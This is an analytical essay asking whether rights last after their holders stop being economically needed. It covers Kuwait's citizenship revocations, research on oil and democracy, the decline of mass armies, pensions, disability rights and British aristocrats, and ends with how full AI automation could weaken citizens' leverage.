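Migrants do most of the other work. In August 2026 a member of the UN's Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination said they numbered about 3.2 million, or 85 percent of the labour force, according to UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Note Kuwait’s* (2026). He added that since July 2025 migrants in the private sector have needed their employer's permission to leave the country. Kuwait's delegation replied that workers could change employers freely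 if the employer broke the contract. The controls resemble the permits that serfs once had to buy, though migrants chose to come and have a country to return to.

The people whose labour Kuwait most needs have the fewest rights, while citizens have had far more and done much less of the work. Some citizens do have leverage through their jobs. In April 2016, Kuwaiti oil workers struck over planned pay changes, and output fell from nearly 3 million barrels a day to 1.1 million. They went back after three days without a firm concession.

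### A parliament that rulers could close

Kuwait became independent from Britain in 1961, and its elected National Assembly first met in 1963. Semafor's *Kuwait continues to tighten citizenship rules* (2026) says the Assembly was once among the most powerful elected bodies in the Gulf. Members could question ministers and force them out, and the emir's choice of crown prince needed their approval. In 2006 they voted to remove an emir who was too ill to rule.

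The constitution lets the emir dissolve the assembly if he holds an election within two months. Emirs ignored that condition twice and governed without a parliament from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992.

Many citizens had no vote even when the assembly was open. The Nationality Law of 1959 distinguished Kuwaitis "by origin", whose families had settled before 1920, from naturalised ones. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* describes how the constitution's drafters kept naturalised citizens out of office and made them wait 20 years to vote. In 1986, just before the first of them would have qualified, the emir extended the wait by ten years. The assembly reclassified naturalised citizens' children as Kuwaitis by origin in 1994 and gave women the vote in 2005.

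Members of the ruling family also used nationality to win votes. In the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, who wanted to become crown prince, had large numbers of Bedouin registered as Kuwaitis by origin so that they would support him. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 percent in 1963 to 45 percent in 1975. Bedouin politicians later became the core of the opposition, and the ruling family came to regret having helped to enfranchise the Bedouin.

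By the 2020s parliament and the government were deadlocked. Parliament had refused for years to let the government borrow, and voters kept electing opposition majorities. Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, who came to power in December 2023, dissolved the assembly in February 2024. Voters elected a new one in April, and he dissolved it on 10 May, before it had met. He also suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

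### Who lost their nationality

The withdrawals began on 4 March 2024 with eleven people, including the exiled founder of an Islamist party. The government opened a telephone line for citizens to report suspected forgers and people with a second nationality. A committee under the interior minister, Fahad Yusuf al-Sabah, reviews the files. Opinio Juris' *The Resurgence of Large-scale Deprivation of Nationality* (2025) quotes a description of anxious Kuwaitis searching the weekly lists for their own and their relatives' names.

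The law already allowed the government to withdraw nationality for fraud or for acquiring another nationality. In September 2024 the cabinet approved much broader grounds, including offences against religion or the emir, threats to the country's economic or social system, and disciplinary dismissal from a government job (International IDEA's *Kuwait* (2024)).

Foreign women who had married Kuwaiti men are the largest group to have lost citizenship. A decree of December 2024 ended naturalisation by marriage, and the government applied it to women who had become citizens as far back as 1987, according to GMA News' *Kuwait strips naturalized citizens of voting rights*. The Newsroom Initiative, an independent monitor, estimates that 31,703 of these women lost their nationality in about eight weeks. Many had given up their first nationality to become Kuwaiti, as the law required, and so became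 stateless.

The government also withdrew nationality from people it had rewarded for exceptional service, including the famous singer Nawal al-Kuwaitiya. The minister explained that artists had already received payment for their work. A third group is people with Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers, who made up most of the cases after the ceasefire in the 2026 Iran war. New Lines Magazine concludes that most people who lost their nationality had obtained it legally.

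The totals are uncertain because the government stopped regularly announcing figures in September 2025. The previous month, the interior minister had put the number at close to 50,000. The Newsroom Initiative, which counts names in the official gazette, reached 71,059 by 15 April 2026, or 4.6 percent of citizens. Four later announcements add more than 3,700:

- 1,266 in late April (Arab Times' *Kuwait Issues 6 Decrees Revoking Citizenship from 1,266, Including Dependents* (2026))
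- more than 2,000 in June (The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026))
- 415 in October, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar (The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026))
- 33 on 6 December (Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026)).

Relatives who got their nationality through someone on the list can lose it too. Several human rights groups therefore put the number affected at 250,000 to 300,000, or between a sixth and a fifth of all citizens. That estimate seems to come from one anonymous Kuwaiti academic, though other people who spoke to New Lines Magazine agreed with it. Nobody has published a calculation for it, so it is much less reliable than the count of names.

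Citizens who kept their nationality also lost political rights. In May 2026 the emir made the Municipal Council wholly appointed; ten of its sixteen members had been elected (Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizens denied right to elect Representatives to Municipal Council* (2026)). In August he took the vote from all naturalised citizens, who had previously gained it after 30 years. IMI Daily's *Kuwait Bars All Naturalized Citizens From Voting or Holding Parliamentary Office* points out that the constitutional article cited to support the ban covers who may sit in parliament, not who may vote for it.

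### Jobs, pensions and property

The government and its critics disagree about what people lose along with their nationality. At the UN in August 2026, Kuwait's delegation said that those affected and their families could keep working, studying and receiving their pensions. Stockwood (2026), in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, reports that people without valid identity papers lose access to banks, health care, jobs and pensions, and have great difficulty exercising their property rights.

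Both accounts may be partly true, because the government lets some groups keep benefits if they meet certain conditions. Maatietopalvelu's *Obtaining and losing Kuwaiti citizenship* (2026), a report by Finland's country information service, sets out the rules for people naturalised for exceptional service. They keep free education and may keep a government job, though not a senior one. They lose these benefits unless they start recovering their earlier nationality within three months and finish within a year. Similar deadlines apply to women naturalised through marriage, whom the government promised pensions and a card saying they should be treated as Kuwaitis.

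A woman whose country of birth refuses to take her back can therefore lose everything through no fault of her own. People who inherited Kuwaiti nationality from a naturalised parent or grandparent may have no earlier nationality to recover. One mother told New Lines Magazine she had depended on a state allowance for widows and housewives and no longer knew how she would pay her rent. The minister has said women naturalised through marriage will get their privileges back only if their security files are clean, so even people who keep their income have a reason to stay quiet.

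### Appeals that have restored nobody

In 2025, the government set up a committee to hear appeals. It answers to the cabinet, which also approves the withdrawals. A February 2026 study cited by Maatietopalvelu found that nobody had recovered their nationality through the committee.

Kuwaiti courts had long been reluctant to review decisions about nationality. In 2016 some members of parliament proposed giving judges control over withdrawals of citizenship, but the Group of 80, a pressure group of Kuwaitis by origin, helped defeat the idea. A decree of April 2026 put all nationality decisions beyond the courts by classing them as acts of sovereignty.

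The government has reversed some of its measures. According to one stateless man, it withdrew nationality from some people in 2018, restored it in 2023 and then withdrew it again. In July 2026 it changed the law so that Kuwaiti women who marry foreigners can keep their nationality, though the same amendments closed the remaining routes to naturalisation (ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026)). Such concessions are at the government's discretion, and people have no way to enforce them.

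### Fraud, identity or money?

The government says it is correcting fraud, enforcing the ban on second nationalities and protecting national identity. Some fraud was real. New Lines Magazine describes a shepherd who gave an official three sheep in return for the completed nationality file of a man nobody could find, with the man's photograph replaced by the shepherd's. But fraud cannot explain why the government also took nationality from tens of thousands of wives who had followed the rules.

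The emir and his minister have also spoken about ancestry. In March 2025 the emir prayed for help in returning Kuwait to its native people, free of "impurities". When an interviewer suggested that the campaign might shrink the population, the minister said the population's size did not matter as long as it consisted of native Kuwaitis and their descendants. Analysts who spoke to AFP thought the government might also want a smaller electorate after years of political crisis. One former member of parliament believed the campaign's real target was democracy.

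Human rights bodies have focused on statelessness and the lack of a fair hearing. The UN human rights office said in May 2025 that it was deeply concerned, especially about people who had given up an earlier nationality (The New Arab's *UN rights office 'concerned' as Kuwaitis lose citizenship*). Kuwait then rejected other governments' recommendations about the withdrawals, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). After the August 2026 hearing, the UN committee urged Kuwait to stop withdrawing nationality without a proper assessment and a transparent procedure (Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026)).

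bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) suggests another motive, that the government wants fewer people to support. Kuwait had run deficits for years, and in 2026 the war on Iran cut off most of its oil exports.

A rentier state has an unusual incentive to exclude people. Suppose 100 citizens share an oil income of 100. If the government excludes 20 of them, the other 80 can have 1.25 each, up from 1. But if the 100 citizens each earned 1 by working, excluding 20 would reduce the country's income to 80 and leave the others no better off. As early as 2009, a Kuwaiti television channel accused Bedouin citizens of being Saudis who wanted to seize the country's wealth.

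The evidence that the government acted to save money is weak, though. The campaign began two years before the war, and Kuwait has one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. The government also let many people keep their salaries and pensions, which reduces the savings. Money may have made the campaign more popular among other citizens without being the reason for it.

### Oil states do not all leave their citizens poor

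Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates do not fit the description of oil states in some papers on AI as places where rulers grow rich and most citizens live in poverty, though some other countries do. Much of the difference comes from the amount of oil per person. Before the 2026 war, Kuwait pumped about 2.5 million barrels a day for 1.5 million citizens, while Nigeria pumped about 1.5 million for more than 220 million people. At $70 a barrel and before any costs, that is over $110 a day for each Kuwaiti citizen and less than 50 cents for each Nigerian, so even a perfectly fair Nigerian government could not have made its people rich from oil alone.

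Kuwait's rulers have shared oil money widely with citizens whose work they did not need, which counts against the strictest version of the leverage theory. But citizens have no secure claim to that money, because the state can withdraw their citizenship. A young Kuwaiti man whose family had broken no rules told New Lines Magazine that he could wake up the next day and no longer be Kuwaiti.

### Does oil income weaken political rights?

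Many statistical studies have examined the theory that oil hinders democracy, which the intelligence curse hypothesis borrows, since the political scientist Michael Ross published *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* in 2001. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income, region and the size of the Muslim population. Ross suggested three reasons. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, it can pay for larger security forces, and its people may not move into the kinds of education and work that lead them to demand a say in government.

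Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can confuse the effects of oil with those of a country's earlier history. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil. Using data going back as far as 1800, they tested whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. They also compared resource producers with neighbours that had few resources, to estimate what would have happened without those resources. They found no general tendency towards dictatorship, and some results suggested that resources helped democracy.

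In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross pointed out that averaging over Haber and Menaldo's two centuries of data would hide an effect that appeared only in the last few decades. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry while prices soared, so each barrel brought rulers far more money. Using the same data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after that change.

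*More Oil, Less Democracy* (Kevin Tsui, 2011) measures oil wealth by discoveries, which depend less on politics than exports do. It estimates that finding 100 billion barrels, about what Kuwait has, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after thirty years than its earlier trend would suggest. But *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes, 2015), which compares each dictatorship with itself over time, finds that oil protected these regimes mainly from overthrow by rival autocrats, perhaps because it paid for larger armies, and not from democratisation.

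The Gulf monarchies may also distort the statistics linking oil to a lack of democracy. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2021), David Waldner and Benjamin Smith argued that some of these small states exist only because Britain protected them, partly for their oil. Without that protection, larger neighbours might have absorbed them. Oil could then explain why the region has so many small monarchies without having made any of them less democratic.

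On balance, large oil revenues since the 1970s have probably helped autocrats stay in power. There is much less evidence that oil turns established democracies into autocracies. Hardly any studies of oil's political effects measure whether people keep their nationality.

### Norway's head start

Norwegians have kept all their political rights since their country discovered a large oilfield in 1969. By then Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for 85 years, and women had been voting in national elections for more than 50. It also had a capable civil service, strong unions and a tax system that reached nearly everyone. Parliament taxed oil companies' profits heavily and set up a state oil company. In 1990 it created a fund to invest the surplus abroad, and since 2001 governments have followed a guideline that limits spending from the fund to its expected return, now put at 3 percent a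 year.

Institutions that existed before the oil money can therefore control it, since politicians who wasted the fund would face voters, newspapers and an opposition trying to replace them. But Norway never became a rentier state. Most adults work, and taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most public spending, so Norwegians kept their economic leverage as well as their institutions. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can become rich from oil, but not what would happen to one that no longer needed its people's work or taxes.

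### What oil does not explain in Kuwait

Kuwait has depended on oil since independence, so that dependence alone cannot explain why the withdrawals began in 2024. Changes in the oil price do not match the history of its parliament well either. The prices below are approximate yearly averages in 2024 dollars.

| Year | What happened to parliament | Oil price per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Emir closed it | $70 |
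| 1981 | It reopened | $125 |
| 1986 | Emir closed it | $40 |
| 1992 | It reopened | $45 |
| 2024 | Emir closed it | $80 |

The emir closed parliament in 1976, a year after Kuwait had taken full control of its oil industry, as Andersen and Ross's argument might predict. But parliament reopened when oil revenue was even higher, and the next emir closed it again during a crash in oil prices.

Security threats fit the history better. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Michael Herb traced the difference between Kuwait's strong parliament and the much weaker one in the similarly rich United Arab Emirates to Iraq's claim on Kuwait in 1961, which gave the emir a reason to seek his people's support through an elected assembly. After Iraq invaded in 1990, leading members of the ruling family decided that a more open parliament would strengthen Kuwait's position abroad, according to New Lines Magazine.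 The government also stopped its weekly withdrawals of citizenship when the Iran war began in February 2026 and resumed them within days of the ceasefire. Kuwait's rulers did not need citizens' work, but they seem to have respected political rights more when they needed citizens' loyalty.

Oil does not explain who lost their nationality either. The lists included surgeons, singers and businesspeople, so the economic value of a citizen's work made little difference. The law had separated original from naturalised citizens since 1959, and activists had spent fifteen years presenting naturalised citizens as outsiders before the emir adopted the activists' language. Countries without oil have taken similar steps. In 2013 a court in the Dominican Republic took nationality from well over 100,000 people of Haitian descent.

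Oil probably made the campaign easier, because Kuwait could exclude many thousands of people without losing much tax revenue, and migrants could replace most of the lost labour. A new emir made the decision after closing parliament, the body most able to stop him. Some people who lost their nationality hope the next emir will restore it. Parliament's suspension is due to end by May 2028, but the ban on naturalised citizens voting has no end date, so they would have no say in electing a new parliament.

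## Rights that lasted after their holders were no longer needed

Kuwait's government took nationality from people whose work it had hardly needed for decades. Elsewhere, groups that lost their economic or military importance have often kept their rights, and some have gained more. Ordinary men still have the vote, although few states now field armies of millions. Pensioners and disabled people have gained large claims on resources, and British aristocrats still own a great deal of land.

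### Men after the mass army

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. He mentioned a theory that Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed many capable soldiers. If military competition once pushed states to invest in their citizens, he suggested, that process could reverse. The decline of mass armies is a partial test of that idea.

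*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) attributes the rise and decline of mass armies to changes in technology. Before railways, armies got much of their food from the land they crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways, which first played a large part in a war in 1859, could carry enough food and ammunition for armies of that size, and the telegraph let generals command them. In the late 20th century, guided weapons could hit distant targets accurately, which made gathering huge numbers of soldiers in one place less useful and more dangerous.

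The three collected figures for thirteen great powers. These are averages for years in which the countries were at war.

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8 percent |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6 percent |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7 percent |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4 percent |

Wartime forces were about 2 million men larger after 1859 than before, allowing for fixed differences between countries. After 1970, when cruise missiles became practical, the share of people in the armed forces fell to roughly its earlier level.

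The evidence is stronger for railways than for missiles. Between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, Britain's navy grew by a little over 150 percent, while its army, which railways could supply, grew by more than 1,200 percent. But great powers fought few wars after 1970, and when Onorato and colleagues leave out both world wars, the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears. They also found no clear link between missiles and the end of conscription. *The Future of Conscription* describes the end of conscription in Western Europe after 1989 as the last step in a long and mostly silent change, since the military had lost much of its traditional role by the 1970s.

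Conscription ended in Britain in 1960, Belgium in 1994, Spain in 2001 and Germany in 2011, according to The Local's *Threat of war* (2025). Governments had offered soldiers more than the vote in return for their service. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues note in *Martial origins of democracy* that many welfare programmes began as support for soldiers and veterans. Obinger suggests that governments came under pressure after wars to repay the "blood tax" of conscription with civic and social rights.

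Every Western European country that ended conscription has kept universal suffrage, which suggests that the right to vote did not depend on continued military service. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam, and 18-year-olds can still vote even though the draft ended in 1973. Britain lowered its voting age to 18 nine years after it stopped calling people up. Russia and Turkey kept conscription but became much less democratic.

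Social rights are harder to judge. Countries that suffered more in the Second World War spent more on welfare in the early 1950s. This difference disappeared about 25 years after the war, while spending kept growing for other reasons. Average public social spending in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from under 18 percent of GDP in 2000 to about 21 percent in 2024. Much of the increase went to a growing number of old people, so it does not mean each person had a stronger claim.

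Some claims did weaken. In 1996 the United States ended poor families' federal entitlement to cash aid. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, for every 100 families in poverty, 68 received this aid that year and 21 did in 2020. The top American income tax rate also fell, from 94 percent in 1944 to 28 percent in 1988. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that mass wars had justified such high rates, because people thought the rich should pay more if others had to fight. Ordinary people may therefore have lost some bargaining power when mass armies ended, though they kept the vote.

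Freedom from military service has followed governments' needs much more closely. As Russia became more threatening, Lithuania brought back conscription in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2023. Croatia passed a law in October 2025 that requires men to do eight weeks of training (OSW, *Short conscription period, big ambitions*, 2025). About 800 recruits reported the following March. At least ten EU countries now have conscription (Trindade Pereira, 2026).

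Germany's military still relies on volunteers. But since January 2026 men turning 18 have had to answer a questionnaire about serving, and from July 2027 men born in 2008 or later must have a medical examination (Bundesregierung's *New attractive military service plan passed*). Men aged 17 to 45 also need approval to stay abroad for more than three months, though getting it is supposed to be a formality. In July 2026 the cabinet backed a bill that would let the army call up reservists without their agreement (The Straits Times' *Germany backs compulsory reservist training to strengthen armed forces*, 2026). The defence minister said in November that he did not need to bring back conscription for now (Deutschlandfunk's *Pistorius sieht Personalplanung der Bundeswehr auf gutem Weg*, 2026).

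These laws show that men's military value had fallen but not disappeared. Governments also still needed their work and taxes, so only one source of men's leverage had weakened. Their experience is evidence against the idea that the vote depends on military service alone, but not against the broader claim that it depends on being needed.

### Pensioners and disabled people

Retired people cannot strike, and few of them could fight, yet their pensions take up a much larger share of GDP than they once did. Britain spent about 2 percent of GDP on state pensions in the mid-20th century and about 5 percent in 2025. Its official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, expects 7.7 percent by the early 2070s. OECD governments spend an average of nearly 8 percent of GDP on pensions, and Italy spends about 16 percent.

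When governments cut pensions, they usually try to spare people who have already retired. Denmark decided in 2025 to raise its retirement age to 70 by 2040, which affects only people who are still working. Cutting current pensioners' incomes tends to be riskier. In 2024 the British government stopped paying a winter heating allowance to about 10 million pensioners, and lost so much support that it restored the payment to most of them within a year.

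One reason for this caution is that old people vote at higher rates. In the 2020 American presidential election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Younger voters also have reasons to support pensions. Most expect to grow old, and without a state pension many would have to support their parents themselves. People also tend to think of a pension as something they have earned.

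In most state pension systems, current workers pay for current pensioners. If a pension is 45% of a wage, each worker pays 15% of their wage when there are three workers per pensioner, and 22.5% when there are two. Workers may accept the higher cost because they expect the next generation to do the same for them. That expectation gives pensioners a kind of security that doesn't come from leverage, but it still depends on having enough people in work.

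Disabled people have had a weaker position. Many work, but employers have often refused to hire them, and most voters do not expect to become disabled. OECD countries spend about 2 percent of GDP on sickness and disability benefits and services, roughly a quarter of what they spend on pensions.

Disabled people won many of their rights by campaigning. In 1977 activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco for nearly four weeks until the government signed rules against discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 applied similar rules to private employers and businesses. In 2006 the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which covers rights including education, independent living and an adequate standard of living. More than 180 countries have joined it, though the US Senate rejected it in 2012.

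Economic interests sometimes helped. Supporters of the 1990 Act argued that it would let more disabled people support themselves, and governments could save money by closing large institutions. But neither argument explains why countries gave more rights to people with severe intellectual disabilities, many of whom will never have a paid job.

Some countries have even given the vote to disabled people who had been denied it. Spain did so in 2018 for about 100,000 people whom courts had disqualified. In 2019 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that excluded more than 80,000 people, most of them because they had a guardian for all their affairs, less than 80 years after German officials had been killing patients judged unable to work. France restored the vote to people under guardianship the same year. The people who gained the vote had almost no economic or military leverage,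 and they could not vote for the change. Their relatives could, and disability organisations campaigned for them, but the relatives were too few to decide many elections. Belief in equal citizenship explains the change better than political pressure does.

That belief has not protected disabled people from every cut. In 2016 the UN committee that monitors the convention found that British welfare reforms had led to grave or systematic violations of disabled people's rights. The government rejected the finding. In 2025 the government tried to tighten the rules for a disability benefit, but withdrew the change after more than 100 of its own MPs threatened to vote against it. It still roughly halved an extra payment for most new claimants who were too ill or disabled to work, to about £50 a week from April 2026. As with pensions, existing claimants fared better than new ones.

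Even basic protections can weaken in an emergency. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health and social care, found that during the Covid-19 pandemic some providers had recorded do-not-resuscitate decisions without consulting the person or their family. It heard of more than 500 such cases in adult social care.

### How aristocrats lost their lead and kept their land

A few thousand families owned most of Britain's land in the 1870s, when cheap grain from North America began to push down farm prices and rents. Industry and finance had become much larger sources of wealth. The aristocracy then lost political power too. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, and in 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 of the peers who had inherited their seats. The same Act gave the peers who lost this privilege an ordinary citizen's right, the vote in general elections, which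 members of the Lords did not have.

Duvenaud uses the aristocracy as a warning that owning assets may not protect people in an economy they no longer run or understand. Before the Industrial Revolution, he told 80,000 Hours, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly failed to share in the new wealth. As he understands it, they ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms" while the country became much richer.

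Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Life after work*, drew nearly the opposite lesson in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that aristocrats lost relative power because other people became richer, but that individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off. A group can live better even with a smaller share of a growing economy. He also compared people who no longer work to retirees, who can live comfortably on savings, investments and government support.

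Both could be right about the same family. Suppose its wealth grows by 1 percent a year and the economy by 2.5 percent. After a century the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen by more than three-quarters. It can buy better food and medicine than its ancestors could, but less influence over Parliament, so whether it is worse off depends partly on what it wants to buy.

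Many landed families that relied on farm rents had to sell land, while those that owned coal or parts of London could become extremely rich. The top rate of tax on large estates at death also rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 80 percent in 1949, although owners found ways to avoid some of the tax. Guy Shrubsole nevertheless estimated in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 percent of England. Duvenaud is right that their advantages did not secure their lead, but they could lose it without losing their legal rights, as Barnett correctly argues.

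Barnett thinks general laws explain how weak people can be safe. He points out that any individual is helpless against the rest of society, yet most people do not live in fear that everyone else will rob or kill them. The laws that protected a duke's land also protected factories, shops and ordinary homes, so voters had reasons to keep those laws even if they disliked dukes.

In Russia, by contrast, the new Bolshevik government abolished landlords' ownership of land without compensation in 1917. Few peasants had comparable property to protect, and many were already seizing estates. So a declining elite does not always keep its property, as Britain's aristocrats did. General laws seem to protect such a group best when more powerful people depend on the same laws. In reply to Barnett, Ian Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up laws to keep humans out of their habitats.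 British aristocrats were never as powerless as those animals, since they could still sue, hire lawyers and influence politicians.

Prisoners are a harder test, because they are unpopular and most in Britain cannot vote. General laws protected them better when other people relied on the same right. Prisoners still have a legal right not to be tortured, which they share with everyone else. But after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2005 that Britain's blanket ban on prisoners voting was unlawful, the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 in 2011 to keep the ban. The government eventually satisfied the Council of Europe, which oversees the court's judgments, with small changes that let very few more prisoners vote.

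### Laws against taking rights away

Some constitutions make rights hard to repeal. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic principles of human dignity and democracy. Other amendments need a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament. A two-thirds requirement protects rights only if the government's opponents can win enough seats to block amendments. In Hungary's 2010 election, the Fidesz party and its ally won about 53 percent of the vote but more than two-thirds of the seats, and the next year they replaced the constitution without needing opposition votes.

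International law also restricts cuts to social rights. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, requires governments to realise these rights progressively, as far as their resources allow. In 1990 the committee that monitors the treaty added that a government must fully justify any deliberate step backwards. In 2012 the committee's chair said that cuts in a crisis should be temporary, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and should leave everyone a minimum level of support. The rule therefore allows some cuts, and the committee cannot force a government to reverse any cut.

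National courts can do more. In 2011 Portugal borrowed €78 billion from the EU and the International Monetary Fund and promised to cut its deficit. Under its 2013 budget, many public employees lost their entire holiday bonus, an extra month's payment, and many pensioners lost most of theirs. The budget also imposed a levy of 5 percent on sickness benefits and 6 percent on unemployment benefits. On 5 April 2013 the Constitutional Court struck these measures down, mainly because they spread the burden unequally or disproportionately. The measures accounted for about €1.3 billion, roughly a quarter of the budget's savings.

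The government obeyed, but it still had to satisfy its lenders. It announced other spending cuts and brought back the levy on benefits, exempting the smallest payments. The court upheld a special charge on larger pensions, but in December 2013 it unanimously blocked a cut of about 10 percent to many public-sector pensions. The rulings protected particular groups and changed who paid, but did not stop austerity.

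Latvia's Constitutional Court went further in December 2009, when it struck down a pension cut of 10 percent, or 70 percent for pensioners who still worked. The government had to repay the money. But Greece kept its pension cuts after the European Committee of Social Rights found in 2012 that they violated the European Social Charter. The power of the enforcing body probably explains this difference more than the wording of the rights does. The Latvian and Portuguese governments accepted their own courts' authority even at a high cost.

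Researchers disagree about how much treaties change what governments do. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Oona Hathaway, 2002) compared 166 countries and found that treaty members often behaved no better than other countries, and sometimes worse. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Beth Simmons, 2009) found more improvement, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor harsh dictatorships. People there had a reason to use a treaty against their government and some chance of succeeding.

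Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter, so governments' records could show no improvement even if their conduct had improved. After he corrected for this, countries that had joined the UN convention against torture tended to have better records. But governments that join may already intend to behave better, and none of this research tests what treaties do once people lose their economic value. Simmons's explanation suggests that treaties would then help less, because they help most when people can organise to enforce them.

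### Are a few decades long enough?

It may be too early to say that these rights have lasted, because rights can erode slowly. Russian peasants lost the right to leave over about 150 years, and Korean families were still giving daughters equal shares of inheritances more than two centuries after the state adopted Neo-Confucianism. Germany ended conscription only in 2011, and the UN disability convention is 20 years old.

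If a group that has lost its leverage had a 5 percent chance of losing a right in each decade, it would have a 77 percent chance of keeping the right for 50 years, but only a 36 percent chance of keeping it for 200. So a right's survival for 50 years in one country is weak evidence that it is safe.

Twenty countries provide better evidence. If each had a 5 percent risk of losing the right every decade, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty would keep it for 50 years would be less than 1 percent. But Western European countries are not independent cases, because they share alliances, trade and legal institutions, and all became richer during this period. The same crisis could threaten rights in many of them at once. Their record makes a rapid, automatic loss of rights unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a slow one.

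These cases are also limited because each group lost its importance, or never had much, in a society that still needed most of its other members. Observing the groups for longer would not remove this limit. Men who no longer had to fight still worked and paid taxes, pensioners could rely on younger workers, and aristocrats kept property that produced an income. Even people with severe disabilities lived among relatives and campaigners who had votes and jobs.

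## What could happen to rights if AI does most of the work

Full automation would take away the jobs of the relatives, campaigners and taxpayers who have protected people without leverage. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of software and research work, but US unemployment was about 4 percent, so human labour in general had not lost its value. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside a few uses such as coding and telemarketing, probably because firms take years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

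Unemployment may also be a late sign of trouble. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect large firms to stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone, and then to automate each higher level of staff in turn. Most people who already had jobs would keep them during the first stage. The forecast is mainly about office work, and Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow the process.

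### How wages could fall below subsistence

People should be able to find a job at some wage because there is always more work to do, but that wage may not buy enough food. Drago and Laine summarise an article for the research organisation Epoch AI in which Matthew Barnett gave three reasons why wages could fall that low.

AI could add the equivalent of billions of workers faster than anyone can build the factories and tools they need. Each extra worker, human or artificial, would have less equipment and add less to output, so wages would fall while the owners of equipment earned more. A shortage of land could have the same effect, as in Domar's model, where a growing population pushed peasants' wages towards subsistence. Human populations stop growing when parents cannot feed their children, but AI does not need food, so wages could fall below subsistence. If an AI can do a person's job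 for $4,000 a year, no employer has a financial reason to pay a person more than that, even if the person needs $10,000 to survive.

Drago and Laine also cite a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse by default. If some tasks keep resisting automation, wages in the model fall sharply but later recover.

*Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy for the distant future, argues that people could earn a great deal even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an AI needs six minutes to do accounts that take a person an hour. If the AI could spend those six minutes on research worth $100, a firm would gain by paying a person up to $100 an hour to do the accounts. But if AIs were so plentiful that six minutes of their time was worth ten cents, nobody would pay the person more than ten cents an hour.

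Wages would depend on whether AI remained scarce compared with the valuable work available. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages could fall if AI and people competed for scarce inputs that people need to live. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that firms might also find people too unreliable to employ at any wage.

Even if wages fell very low, people could avoid poverty by living on investments or state payments. But most would then depend on whoever controlled that income.

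### Why governments might need their citizens less

States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two centuries. One explanation for the change is that industry reduced elites' fear of voters and made them more afraid to refuse people the vote. Voters could divide up a landowner's estate but not easily a car factory, and the factory's owner benefited from schools that trained workers. Elites also found it harder to ignore crowds in cities and soldiers in mass armies than scattered peasants.

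Automation could reverse much of this. Owners would gain nothing from educating people they did not employ, and people living on state payments would have good reason to vote for higher ones. Democracy may then turn out to have flourished only between industrialisation and automation. Two centuries of democracy are too few to show that it will last. But the number of earlier dictatorships is weak evidence of how people would govern rich, automated societies, because most of those dictatorships ruled poor farming ones.

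*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people influence governments and markets mainly without trying to. They can vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also have influence because governments and markets need them to function. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did the work and AI companies did more of the buying, firms would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

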